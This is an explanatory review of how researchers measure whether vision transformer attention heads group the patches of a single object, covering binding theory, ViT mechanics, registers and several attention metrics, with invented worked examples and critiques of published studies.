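# Do attention heads in vision transformers group the patches of one object, and how is this measured?

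## What is object binding, and where could it happen in a vision transformer?

Object binding means representing which features, or which parts of an image, belong to the same object. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a photograph of two zebras. A program can correctly label every patch of striped hide "zebra" without identifying which leg goes with which head. A vision transformer, a standard kind of image model, cuts the image into small square patches and holds one vector of numbers for each. Its attention heads set how much information each patch takes from every other patch, so they are the natural place to look for a mechanism that ties the patches of one zebra together.

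The problem comes from the study of human vision. Treisman (1998), in *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, described it as the question of how people select the separate features of objects and put them together in the correct combinations. Her feature integration theory holds that the visual system first analyses colour, shape and so on in parallel streams, and then joins whatever features it finds at an attended location. Much of the evidence comes from search tasks. People quickly find a target that differs from its surroundings in one feature, but, as the review *Attention and binding in visual working memory* recounts, they are slow with a blue square among red squares and blue triangles, where only the combination gives the target away. Without attention, on this theory, features stay loose and can change places between objects, a claim that Reuther, Chakravarthi and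 Hunt (2019) summarise in *The eye that binds*. (Attention in a transformer shares the name but works differently: every patch gathers information at once, with no spotlight moving from place to place.)

Christoph von der Malsburg brought the word "binding" into neuroscience in 1981, borrowing it from variable binding in computer science, according to *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025). The standard statement of the binding problem for neural networks is *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple and a green pear activate all four, and so do a green apple and a red pear. The active units therefore don't show which color belongs to which fruit.

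Greff and colleagues argued that ordinary networks cannot bind flexibly because their architecture and weights, which are fixed after training, largely determine where information flows. Li and colleagues report two further doubts from cognitive scientists. The first is that vision transformers are feedforward, meaning that information passes through once, without the recurrence that could refine a first guess about the objects. The second is that a purely connectionist system, one built only from learned numerical connections, cannot process symbols. The fixed-routing objection applies less to transformers than to older networks, because a transformer computes new attention weights for every image and only the rule for computing them is fixed. The lack of recurrence is a partial limit, since patches in a 24-layer model can still exchange information 24 times. Li and colleagues reply to all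 these objections that a network can still learn a mechanism that isn't built in, so experiments can settle the dispute.

### Patches, layers and heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, and *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch is 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), which a learned linear map turns into the patch's token, the vector that the model works on from then on.

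Attention alone does not account for the layout of the patches, so shuffling them would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. The model therefore adds a learned position embedding to each token. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about two-dimensional space, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. Position matters a good deal for binding because two pixel-identical patches on two identical zebras enter the network with the same content, and only their positions can begin to distinguish them.

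The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer $\ell$ has an attention step (MSA) and a small feedforward network (MLP), and each of these adds its output to what was there before:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. The running sum $z$ is the residual stream. The MLP processes every token separately, so information can move between patches only through attention. Li and colleagues build their study on this fact, reasoning that any grouping of patches must arise through relations between tokens.

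Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. ViT-Base, a common size, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total, and ViT-Large has 24 layers of 16. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information. They found that even in the lowest layers, some heads gathered it from across most of the image, while others gathered it from nearby patches.

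### One row of attention

For a single head, let $h_i$ be the normalised vector of patch $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

It then compares the query of patch $i$ with the key of every patch $j$, and uses the result to take a weighted average of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

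$d$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, 64 in ViT-Base. The exponential-and-divide step, called the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because the dot product of $q$ and $k$ has variance $d$ if their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Without this scaling, a large $d$ would produce large scores, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one patch, and the training gradients would become tiny.

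Take four patches with invented numbers: the head of zebra A, a leg of zebra A, the head of zebra B, and some grass. The row for A's head, with $\sqrt{d} = 8$, might be:

| Key of | Dot product with the query of A's head | Divided by 8 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's head | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| A's leg | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| B's head | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

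Each patch also has a value with two entries, the first for "zebra" and the second for "leg". The value is (1, 0) for either head, (1, 1) for the leg and (0, 0) for the grass. The weighted average for A's head is (0.93, 0.53), so it has received information about a leg from the right animal. But the first entry would look much the same if the weight on A's leg had gone to a leg of B. The leg has its own query and its own row of weights, so its weight on the head can be lower than the head's weight on the leg.

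The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, passes them through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Same-object information could sit in the residual vectors, in the queries and keys that determine which patches a patch reads from, or in the values it reads, and finding it in one of these places does not guarantee that it is in another. Li and colleagues look mainly in the residual stream, using a classifier trained to detect a relation they call IsSameObject. Sabri and colleagues compare all of these places directly.

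### Seven ways to train the same architecture

The architecture leaves open what the heads will do, and training settles it. Researchers on binding mostly compare models from seven training methods.

| Method | Training task |
|---|---|
| DINO | Give matching outputs for different crops of one image, without labels |
| DINOv2 | The DINO task, plus predicting a second network's output for masked patches |
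| DINOv3 | A successor to DINOv2, self-supervised on a far larger image collection |
| CLIP | Match each image with its own caption and not with the other captions in the batch |
| SigLIP | Also images and captions, with a separate match-or-no-match decision for every pair |
| MAE (masked autoencoder) | Reconstruct hidden patches from the visible ones |
| Supervised ImageNet | Predict the class label that people gave the image |

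*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of the image. The student receives those and several small crops, and is trained to minimise $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the teacher's and student's output distributions. The student's output for a crop that shows little more than a zebra's leg is therefore trained to match the teacher's output for a crop of most of the scene. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps this loss, adds one of the same form for individual masked patches, and trains on 142 million curated images.

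None of the seven methods supplies object masks or any other record of which patch belongs to which individual object. Li and colleagues suggest that training DINO for consistency across crops favours features of whole objects, and that a caption such as "the red car" can act as a pointer that groups the car's patches. These guesses are plausible, but the same paper lists the effect of training objectives as something that still needs analysis.

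### [CLS] and register tokens

In addition to the patch tokens, Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra learned vector, [CLS] (for "class"), at the front of the sequence and read the classification from its final state. DINO is trained without labels, but its [CLS] token also collects information from the whole image. The well-known DINO attention maps, in which a bird or a dog stands out from its surroundings, show the [CLS] row, which is how much that token takes from each patch. They don't show how much the patches take from each other.

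Large models also use some patch tokens for other purposes. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have roughly ten times the usual norm (vector length). These tokens are mostly in uniform background that looks like its surroundings. A linear classifier could recover their grid position only 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for normal tokens. Yet a classifier given one of them at random identified the aircraft model in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for a normal token. The model seems to discard the local content of a patch of sky and store a summary of the image there. This makes grouping harder to study, because a zebra patch that attends strongly to a patch of sky may be retrieving that summary rather than being grouped with the sky.

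To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, which the model can use for storage and discards at the end. With registers, the outliers disappeared. The score of LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, then rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images with DINOv2 features, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with features from the CLIP-style model OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

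The diagnosis does not hold for every model. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed much of it for the largest DINOv2, but in DINOv2-Large they found patches with very high [CLS] attention and an ordinary norm. They also found high-norm tokens in some small models, but none in DINO or DINOv2-Base. Filtering tokens by norm therefore does not guarantee clean attention maps. [CLS] and registers, however, are easy to exclude. When Sabri and colleagues compute where in the image a patch attends, they drop both and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

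### Four senses of "grouping"

Papers use "grouping" for at least four different things, and the loosest is telling foreground from background. If all three zebra patches in the invented row above had a scaled score of 1 and the grass had 0, each zebra patch would get a weight of about 0.30 and the grass 0.11. This head would separate animals from grass, but it would give A's leg exactly as much weight as B's head. The best-known result on DINO measures this kind of grouping. The survey *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made by thresholding DINO's attention maps have a Jaccard similarity (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 45.9 with the true masks, against 27.3 for a supervised model. The gap is large, but it doesn't show whether DINO can keep two zebras apart.

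Grouping by category would put all zebra patches together and leave out those of a passing truck. Oquab and colleagues show something close to this in a figure where they reduce DINOv2's patch vectors to their three main directions of variation and display these as colours. The same parts get the same colour in different images, even when pose and style change. This is useful for recognition but can hinder binding, because the head of zebra A then resembles the head of zebra B more than it resembles zebra A's own leg.

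Only grouping by instance answers the question about the two zebras, and a model can group patches by category without grouping them by instance. Li and colleagues found that, in an image of several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers kept the cars apart while its later layers increasingly merged them. Instance and category information can even be split within a single head. In the heads that Sabri and colleagues singled out, queries and keys better indicated which individual a patch belongs to, while values better indicated its category.

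The remaining sense of binding is the joining of parts into a whole. Zebras are an easy case because their stripes cover the whole animal, so a head that merely links similar-looking patches would do fairly well. A person's face and trousers look very different, which is why Sabri and colleagues also test pairs of different body parts, taken either from one person or from two. How far a whole extends is partly a matter of convention. Greff and colleagues point out that what counts as an object depends on context and task, and is hard to define even for a tree or a river. A wheel is an object to a mechanic but part of the bus to a passenger, so a head that groups just the wheel's patches has failed only if the annotator outlined the whole bus.

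## How is attention within an object compared with attention between objects?

Once an annotator has outlined the objects, a researcher can label each patch with the object it shows and add up its attention to each object and to the background. There are several ways of adding it up, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same head. In an invented example, zebra A covers 20 of the 196 patches in an image, zebra B covers 10, and the other 166 are background. In one head, a patch of A puts 0.30 of its attention on A, 0.05 on B and 0.65 on the background.

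Patch $i$ puts weight $a_{ij}$ on patch $j$, after we drop [CLS] and the registers and rescale the rest of each attention row to sum to one. The set $O(i)$ contains the patches on the same object as $i$, and the image has $N$ patches.

### Shares, masks and object size

The simplest measure is the within-object attention share:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \in O(i)} a_{ij}$$

For the patch of A it is 0.30. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compute nearly the same thing as an inner product between an attention map and an object mask:

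$$\langle a_i, m \rangle = \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for a patch inside the mask and 0 for a patch outside it, though a mask scaled down to the patch grid can have fractional values along its edge. With a clean mask of A, the result is again 0.30.

The meaning of the score depends on what the mask covers. Pan and colleagues use the Odd-One-Out dataset, whose 2,001 images each show a group of similar objects (the distractors) and one object that differs (the target). They take one query patch from the target and one from the distractors, and compare both attention maps with masks of the target, the distractors and the background. They count target-to-target and distractor-to-distractor attention together as attention on the same objects. But the distractor mask covers the whole group, so only the target half of the measure is about a single object. If zebras A and B were both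 distractors, the patch of A would score 0.35 even if all of that attention went to B.

*Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) uses a still coarser measure, the ratio of attention on object regions to attention on the background. If both zebras count as object, the ratio is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. A second version removes all weights below some percentage of the peak before taking the ratio, to test whether the strongest attention is on the object. Neither version compares one object with another.

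None of these figures allows for the size of the object. If a head spread its attention evenly over the image, A would still get 20/196, or 0.10, because it fills a tenth of the grid. B would get 0.05 and the background 0.85. Dividing the observed share by the even share gives

$$e_i = \frac{w_i}{|O(i)|/N} = \frac{0.30}{20/196} \approx 2.9$$

The same division gives 0.98 for B and 0.77 for the background. So the patch attends to its own zebra almost three times as much as expected by chance, and to the other zebra about as much as expected by chance, even though the background gets most of the attention. The largest possible ratio depends on the object's size. It is 9.8 for A (196/20) and 2 for a bus that fills half the picture, so small objects can dominate an average over many images.

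A head can also beat the benchmark of even attention without any information about objects. Suppose it gives equal weight to a patch and its eight neighbours, whatever they show. For a patch in the middle of A, all nine lie on the zebra, so the head reaches the full 9.8. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of models trained on protein sequences, is a useful precedent. It compares the background frequency of contacts between amino acids with the proportion of a head's attention that falls on pairs in contact. It then repeats the ranking of heads on null models, which show what scores to expect when the learned structure is missing.

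Another option is to take the benchmark from a second image. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, measure how much attention the neighbours of a patch on a blob's outline give to that patch, once with the outline running unbroken through it and once with the patch rotated so that the outline breaks. Their continuity sensitivity index is

$$S = \frac{\text{largest neighbour-to-patch weight, outline unbroken}}{\text{largest neighbour-to-patch weight, patch rotated}}$$

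with a floor of 1. The patch has the same pixels and the same position in both images, so neither its content nor its distance from the neighbours can explain a high index. But an index of 8 can come from weights of 0.4 and 0.05 or from weights of 0.004 and 0.0005. And because of the floor, a head that responds more to broken outlines gets the same score as a head that doesn't respond to outlines at all. The images contain a single blob, so the index can't show whether a head keeps two objects apart.

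### Attention per patch, within against between

To compare the two zebras directly, one can divide the attention on each by its number of patches. With $O'$ as the patches of the other object,

$$r_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|O(i)|}\sum_{j \in O(i)} a_{ij}}{\frac{1}{|O'|}\sum_{j \in O'} a_{ij}} = \frac{0.30/20}{0.05/10} = \frac{0.015}{0.005} = 3$$

On average, a patch of A gets three times as much attention weight as a patch of B. This ratio measures binding more directly than the share does, because a head that only separates animals from grass would have a ratio of 1.

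However, the ratio ignores the background. A patch that puts 0.003 of its attention on A, 0.0005 on B and the rest on the background also scores 3, although it pays almost no attention to either animal. The ratio is also unstable when the other object gets very little attention: if B's share fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the score would rise to 30. Reporting the two averages next to the ratio is safer.

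### The local/global score

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied models that they had trained further to judge whether two simple coloured shapes are the same. They wanted one number per head that shows whether it moves information inside an object or out of it. For each object they take the proportion of attention from its patches that goes to patches outside it, with [CLS] excluded. An image gets the larger of its two proportions, and the score of the head is the average over 500 "same" and 500 "different" images:

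$$G = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{\text{images}} \max\left(1 - \bar{w}_1,\; 1 - \bar{w}_2\right)$$

$\bar{w}_1$ and $\bar{w}_2$ are the mean within-object shares of the two objects. A head is local if its score is near 0 and global if its score is near 1.

Suppose all patches of A behave like the one in the example, and the patches of B mirror them, with 0.30 of their attention on B, 0.05 on A and 0.65 on the background. Both proportions are then 0.70, and so is the score for the image. That looks global on a scale from 0 to 1, although A gets 2.9 times its chance share and B gets 5.9 times. The scale does not correct for object size. Attention spread evenly over all patches would score 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, so 0.70 is much more local than chance. The difference from chance is larger in the images that Lepori and colleagues used, where in most models each object covers exactly four patches.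 With 196 patches, evenly spread attention would score 0.98, and a head that scores 0.70 gives each object about 15 times its chance share or more.

Scoring an image by the worse of its two objects is strict. If the patches of B kept only 0.20 of their attention on B, the image would score at least 0.80, however much attention the patches of A kept on A. This suits a search for heads that behave the same way on every object, but the smaller or more unusual object can determine the score.

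The score also counts both attention to the other object and attention to the background as global. Lepori and colleagues included the background because they saw models move object information into background patches that served as registers. To separate the two, they also plot the highest share of attention that any head in each layer gives to the same object, to the other object and to the background. These three maxima can come from different heads, so they needn't add up to one.

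"Local" here means within one object, regardless of distance. Attention distance, a measure from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, weights the distance between patches by the attention between them. A head that attends from the front of a bus to its rear therefore has a long attention distance but a low local/global score.

### Ranking pairs of patches

The measures so far add up attention. Same-instance AUC asks instead whether a head gives higher scores to pairs of patches from one object than to pairs from two. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-instance pair outscores a randomly chosen different-instance pair. With $P$ as the set of same-instance pairs, $Q$ as the set of different-instance pairs and $s$ as the score of a pair,

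$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_p > s_q] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_q] \right)$$

Each win counts 1 and each tie counts a half.

For example, three pairs of patches within zebra A might have attention scores of 0.030, 0.010 and 0.005, and three pairs with one patch on each zebra might have scores of 0.008, 0.004 and 0.003. Comparing each same-instance pair with each cross-instance pair gives nine comparisons. The same-instance pair has the higher score in all of them except 0.005 against 0.008, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The two sets average 0.015 and 0.005, as in the ratio above.

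If the same-instance scores were instead 0.041, 0.002 and 0.002, and every different-instance score were 0.005, the averages would still be 0.015 and 0.005 and the ratio would still be 3, because of one strong link inside the zebra. But only that link's score would be higher than the different-instance scores, so the AUC would fall to 3/9, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. AUC has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the size of the scores. If all six original scores were a thousand times smaller, the AUC would still be 0.89, even if the head had hardly any effect on what these patches receive from each other.

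Accuracy depends on the proportion of same-object and different-object pairs. Most pairs of patches in an image come from different objects, so in the setup of Li and colleagues, a classifier that labels every pair "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trains probes on equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Because a fixed decision threshold can favour one of the two labels, Singal reports AUC where a single figure is needed. AUC needs no threshold, and its chance level is 0.5 whatever the proportion of pairs.

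*Objects as Addresses* computes an AUC for each image and averages them with equal weight, so that images with many patches on objects don't count far more than images with few. The confidence intervals come from 5,000 resamples of whole images rather than single pairs. Resampling images is right because pairs from the same image share patches and so aren't independent.

If the different-instance pairs are further apart than the same-instance pairs, a head whose attention depends only on distance will get a high AUC, so Sabri and colleagues match the pairs by offset.

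Li and colleagues relate attention to binding by computing the Pearson correlation between attention weights and their probe's IsSameObject scores. The probe's mistakes affect this correlation, because the scores are its output and not the annotator's labels. A few very large attention weights can also dominate the correlation, whereas an AUC depends only on how the weights rank.

### Comparing whole attention rows

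Two patches can belong together in a head without attending to each other. The head and the leg of a zebra might both read from its torso. To catch this, Sabri and colleagues compare the full attention rows of two patches with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of overlap between two distributions:

$$BC_{ij} = \sum_k \sqrt{a_{ik}\, a_{jk}}$$

It is 1 if the two rows are identical and 0 if they have no destination in common.

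Assume for simplicity that attention is spread evenly within each region. Two patches of A with shares of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 then overlap completely, at 1. A patch of A and a patch of B, whose shares are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, overlap by

$$\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.05} + \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.30} + \sqrt{0.65 \times 0.65} \approx 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.65 \approx 0.89$$

The second figure is high because both patches attend mostly to the same background. It is still lower than the first, and this difference is what matters, so the overlap works best as the score for each pair of patches when computing an AUC.

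The coefficient does not depend on which region the patches attend to. If the patches of zebra A attend to zebra B and the patches of B attend to A, the head scores low on every measure of attention within an object, but its rows separate the two zebras exactly as well as if each zebra's patches attended to that same zebra.

| Head | Share of A's patch on A | Times chance | Within/between per patch | Share leaving A | Row overlap, two patches of A | Row overlap, A and B |
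|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.30 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Even attention | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossed | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A high AUC for row overlap shows that patches of one object attend to similar places, but a second measurement is needed to show where those places are. If all patches attend to the same place, overlap within an object is harder to distinguish from overlap between objects. Sabri and colleagues found that the selected SigLIP head sends about a third of each patch's attention to one patch, so any two rows overlap by at least about a third, whether or not their patches belong to the same object. SigLIP was the only one of their eight models in which row overlap did worse than direct attention.

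### Choices that change the result

A patch's attention to itself counts as attention within its object, and it can make up most of the score. If 0.20 of the 0.30 in the example goes from the patch to itself, the other 19 patches of A share 0.10, or 0.0053 each, against 0.005 for each patch of B. Without self-attention, the within/between ratio drops from 3 to 1.05. When Lepori and colleagues use their score as a training signal, they note that a model could reach the best within-object value by having a patch attend only to itself. In the one model they tested with 32-pixel patches, every object fits inside a single patch, so all within-object attention is self-attention. AUCs over pairs avoid this problem if each pair consists of two different patches.

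[CLS] and the registers matter because they can take a large part of the row's attention. Suppose they took 0.40 before rescaling. The raw weights would be 0.18 on A, 0.03 on B and 0.39 on the background. The share on patches outside A is 0.42 without rescaling, which makes the head look fairly local, and 0.70 with rescaling. The within/between ratio is 3 either way. Sabri and colleagues rescale when they compare whole rows, but their score for direct attention uses the raw weights, so a patch with more attention on the special tokens has lower scores with all other patches. Rescaling also leaves in the row, as background, any ordinary patches that a model uses for storage.

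Membership of an object is mutual, while the attention weights in the two directions can differ. Sabri and colleagues therefore score each pair by the average of the two:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{ij} + A_{ji}\right)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the raw attention weight. A one-way link of 0.030 gets the same score as a link of 0.015 in each direction. This is harmless when measuring whether patches belong to the same object, but the score doesn't reveal heads in which all patches of an object attend to one part of it and that part attends elsewhere.

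A large share of an object's patches can lie on its outline. If zebra A were a block of 5 by 4 patches, 14 of its 20 patches would lie on the edge, and many of them would include some grass. Singal assigns each patch by majority vote among its pixels. Sabri and colleagues require one object to fill at least 60% of the patch, and raise this to 90% for their test on body parts. A patch that is 55% zebra therefore counts as zebra under Singal's rule but gets no object label under either of Sabri and colleagues' thresholds. Suppose a strict rule moves six edge patches, which had received 0.08 of the attention, from A to the background. The share on A drops to 0.22 and the local/global score rises to 0.78, so the head seems less tied to the object. But A now has only 14 patches, and its share relative to chance rises slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1. Lepori and colleagues avoid the problem by using artificial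 images in which no object crosses the border of its assigned patches, which can't be done with photographs.

Averaging over heads can hide a single head that groups the patches of an object. If the patches of object A put 0.90 of their attention on A in one of twelve heads and spread it evenly over the image in the other eleven, the average share on A is about 0.17. For the attention maps in the original vision transformer paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads and then multiplied the matrices of successive layers. These maps trace information through the whole network, so they can't show what any single head does.

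*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) measures the differences between heads that averaging hides. It computes Shannon entropy, scaled so that even attention scores 1 and attention on a single patch scores 0, for each head and for the average of the heads. If one head attends evenly to zebra A only and another attends evenly to zebra B only, their entropies are 0.57 and 0.44, with a mean of 0.50, but the entropy of their averaged attention is 0.63. Such a gap shows that heads concentrate on different regions. Entropy doesn't use object labels, though, so the regions might be unrelated to objects.

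Picking the best head creates the opposite risk. If 144 useless heads had AUCs scattered around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would score about 0.55 on average by luck. *BERTology Meets Biology* uses a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for each head stricter in proportion to the number of tests. Sabri and colleagues choose their heads on 102 images from the Pascal VOC dataset and measure them on 101 others, then apply the same heads unchanged to 1,414 images from COCO, another annotated photo dataset. Measuring on new images removes the bias from the reported score, because a head that was lucky on the first set has no advantage on the others.

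The chosen head may not be the only candidate, or a stable one. Sabri and colleagues say that the top head can change with the scoring convention. In their ImageNet-supervised model, direct attention reaches an AUC of .648 on the held-out VOC images when the head is chosen for direct attention itself, but only .495, about chance, with the head that won the overall comparison of query, key and attention scores. When they repeatedly split the development images at random, the same selection rule picked that winning head in only 8% of the splits.

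## Do heads attend more within an object than between objects?

In the early layers of many vision transformers, patches on an object put more of their attention on that object than on other objects or the background. This difference usually fades in deeper layers. None of the studies behind these two findings, which date from 2021 to 2024, compared same-object and different-object patches at matched distances, so heads that attend mostly to nearby patches could have produced much of the result. The main new work from 2026 instead measures how well heads separate objects from background.

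### DINO's [CLS] maps

The idea that attention picks out objects comes largely from maps of the [CLS] token's attention. As Pan and colleagues recount, the original vision transformer paper showed this token attending to objects, and Caron and colleagues then found much clearer outlines in the self-supervised DINO. But these maps leave out the attention weights between patches, so even if both zebras are highlighted, the maps don't show whether a patch on A's leg attends to A's head.

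Some researchers later built segmentation methods by combining the attention maps of individual patches. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) summarizes the results for self-supervised models as showing that the patches with the highest affinity to a given patch (those the model links to it most strongly) are likely to be on the same object. But adjacent patches are also likely to be on the same object, especially in a photograph of one large animal, so without a comparison with distance, this is weak evidence that the models group patches by object.

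### Grouping by visual similarity

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention is based on similarity. On their account, the dot product of a query and a key measures how compatible two patches are, and attention then moves each patch's vector towards those of the patches it matches. This should produce clusters of patches with similar vectors. They compare the process to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique that repeatedly adjusts the label at each location to fit the labels of its neighbours. Each transformer layer would perform one round of adjustment. They don't count this as attention in the human sense, because human attention also depends on feedback from goals and expectations, which a feedforward network lacks.

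Queries and keys come from two different matrices, so two identical patches can have a low query-key dot product and two very different patches a high one. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a head links similar patches.

Their own measurements used 1,800 artificial images. Each shows four rows of small figures from two alternating groups, which differ in one feature: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. The figures might be red stars in one row and blue stars in the next. Mehrani and Tsotsos did not look at the attention weights. They took the output of each layer's attention step, one channel (vector component) at a time, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and averaged it over the figures of each group to get $A_1$ and $A_2$. Their grouping index is

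$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

An index of 0.2 means that one group has 1.5 times the average output of the other, and an index of 0.6 means four times. In ViT-Base, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer and for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other models tested, from the DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT families, also scored clearly above 0 in all but a few first and last layers. In one DeiT model, it made little difference whether a figure fitted inside one patch or spanned several. The contrast between figures and background, however, fell steeply with depth in ViT-Base.

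However, the index can be above 0 even if patches exchange no information. If every patch attended only to itself, its output would be its own value vector, and red and blue patches have different value vectors. Random variation can also only raise the index, because the formula takes the absolute difference. So the experiment shows that the output of attention preserves differences in colour, shape and size, but it can't show that attention created the groups.

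The groups also don't suit the question about the two zebras, because all the red stars belong to one group although each star is a separate object. A head that linked the stars would be grouping by appearance across objects, and it would also group zebra A with zebra B.

In a second experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos tested whether the output of attention makes an odd item stand out. They used 2,514 artificial images, each showing a 7 by 7 grid with one odd item (the target), and the 2,001 Odd-One-Out photographs that Pan and colleagues later adopted. For the artificial images, they averaged each layer's attention output into a single map and visited its peaks in order until they reached the target. In most layers of ViT-Base, they found the target less often than a random search would have. In the photographs, the peak on the target was lower than the highest peak on the distractors in every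 model and layer except the later layers of two BEiT models. These results are relevant to their claim that the mechanism isn't attention in the human sense, but less relevant to binding, since a head can group the patches of one apple without making that apple more prominent than the rest.

### Objects of four patches

Lepori and colleagues measured the attention weights directly. They took a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches and trained it further on 6,400 images of two small objects on a white background. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and the model had to judge whether the two matched in both shape and colour. A harder version of the task shows two pairs of objects, and the model must judge whether the relation within each pair is the same. For example, both pairs might consist of two different objects. They then computed each head's local/global score, averaged over 1,000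 images.

Counting layers from 0, local heads, which keep attention from an object's patches within that object, dominate layers 0 to 5. The within-object share of attention in any single head is highest at layer 3. Attention to the other object also rises, peaking at layer 6, or at layer 5 in the harder task. Attention to the background starts to grow around layer 4, and after layer 6 the background receives nearly all the attention from object patches. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a perceptual stage, in which the model assembles each object, followed by a relational stage, in which it compares them. A model trained on the two-object task from random weights had almost no local heads.

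The image layout weakens this comparison. Each object fills a block of 2 by 2 patches, so attending within an object is almost the same as attending to very close patches. Three invented heads that use no information about objects show how much this affects the comparison.

| What the head does | Within-object share | Local/global score |
|---|---|---|
| Every patch attends only to itself | 1.00 | 0.00 |
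| Weight falls steeply with distance (1 for the patch itself, 0.135 for each side neighbour, 0.018 for each diagonal one) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Equal weight on the patch and its eight neighbours | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Equal weight on all 196 patches | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first head would count as perfectly local and the second as strongly local. Even the third gives the object about 22 times the share of attention expected by chance.

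In the model with 32-pixel patches, each object is a single patch, so within-object attention is always self-attention. Lepori and colleagues found that within-object attention peaked at layer 3 in this model too, and that attention to the other object peaked at the same layers as before. A peak at layer 3 can therefore appear even when there are no parts to group. This does not prove that the 16-pixel model also relies on self-attention, and one head they examined closely suggests otherwise. In head 9 of layer 5, each of an object's four patches attends to all four. But their plot of this head covers only the eight patches on the two objects, so it would not show any attention to the white patches around them. A head that favours nearby non-white patches would produce the same plot.

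Similar appearance is another possible explanation. In the "same" images, the two objects have the same colour and shape, so a head that matched colours wherever they occurred would split its attention evenly between them and score 0.5. In an image where the objects had different colours, it would score 0. If half the images were of each kind, its average would be 0.25, which again looks local. Separate averages for "same" and "different" images would reveal such a head, but the score averages over both kinds together.

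The comparison with the model trained from random weights answers part of this. Both models saw images with the same layout, so the layout alone does not produce local heads, and something in CLIP's earlier training must have. That something could still be a habit of attending to close patches. Lepori and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Raghu and colleagues that models trained on more data tend to learn short-range attention in their early layers, and they suspect that the amount of data explains the differences between their own models:

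| Earlier training | Images in earlier training | Test accuracy, two-object task | Local heads first, global heads later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | Yes, less cleanly |
| Supervised ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | Loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | No, mixed throughout |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | No, mixed throughout |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | No, almost no local heads |

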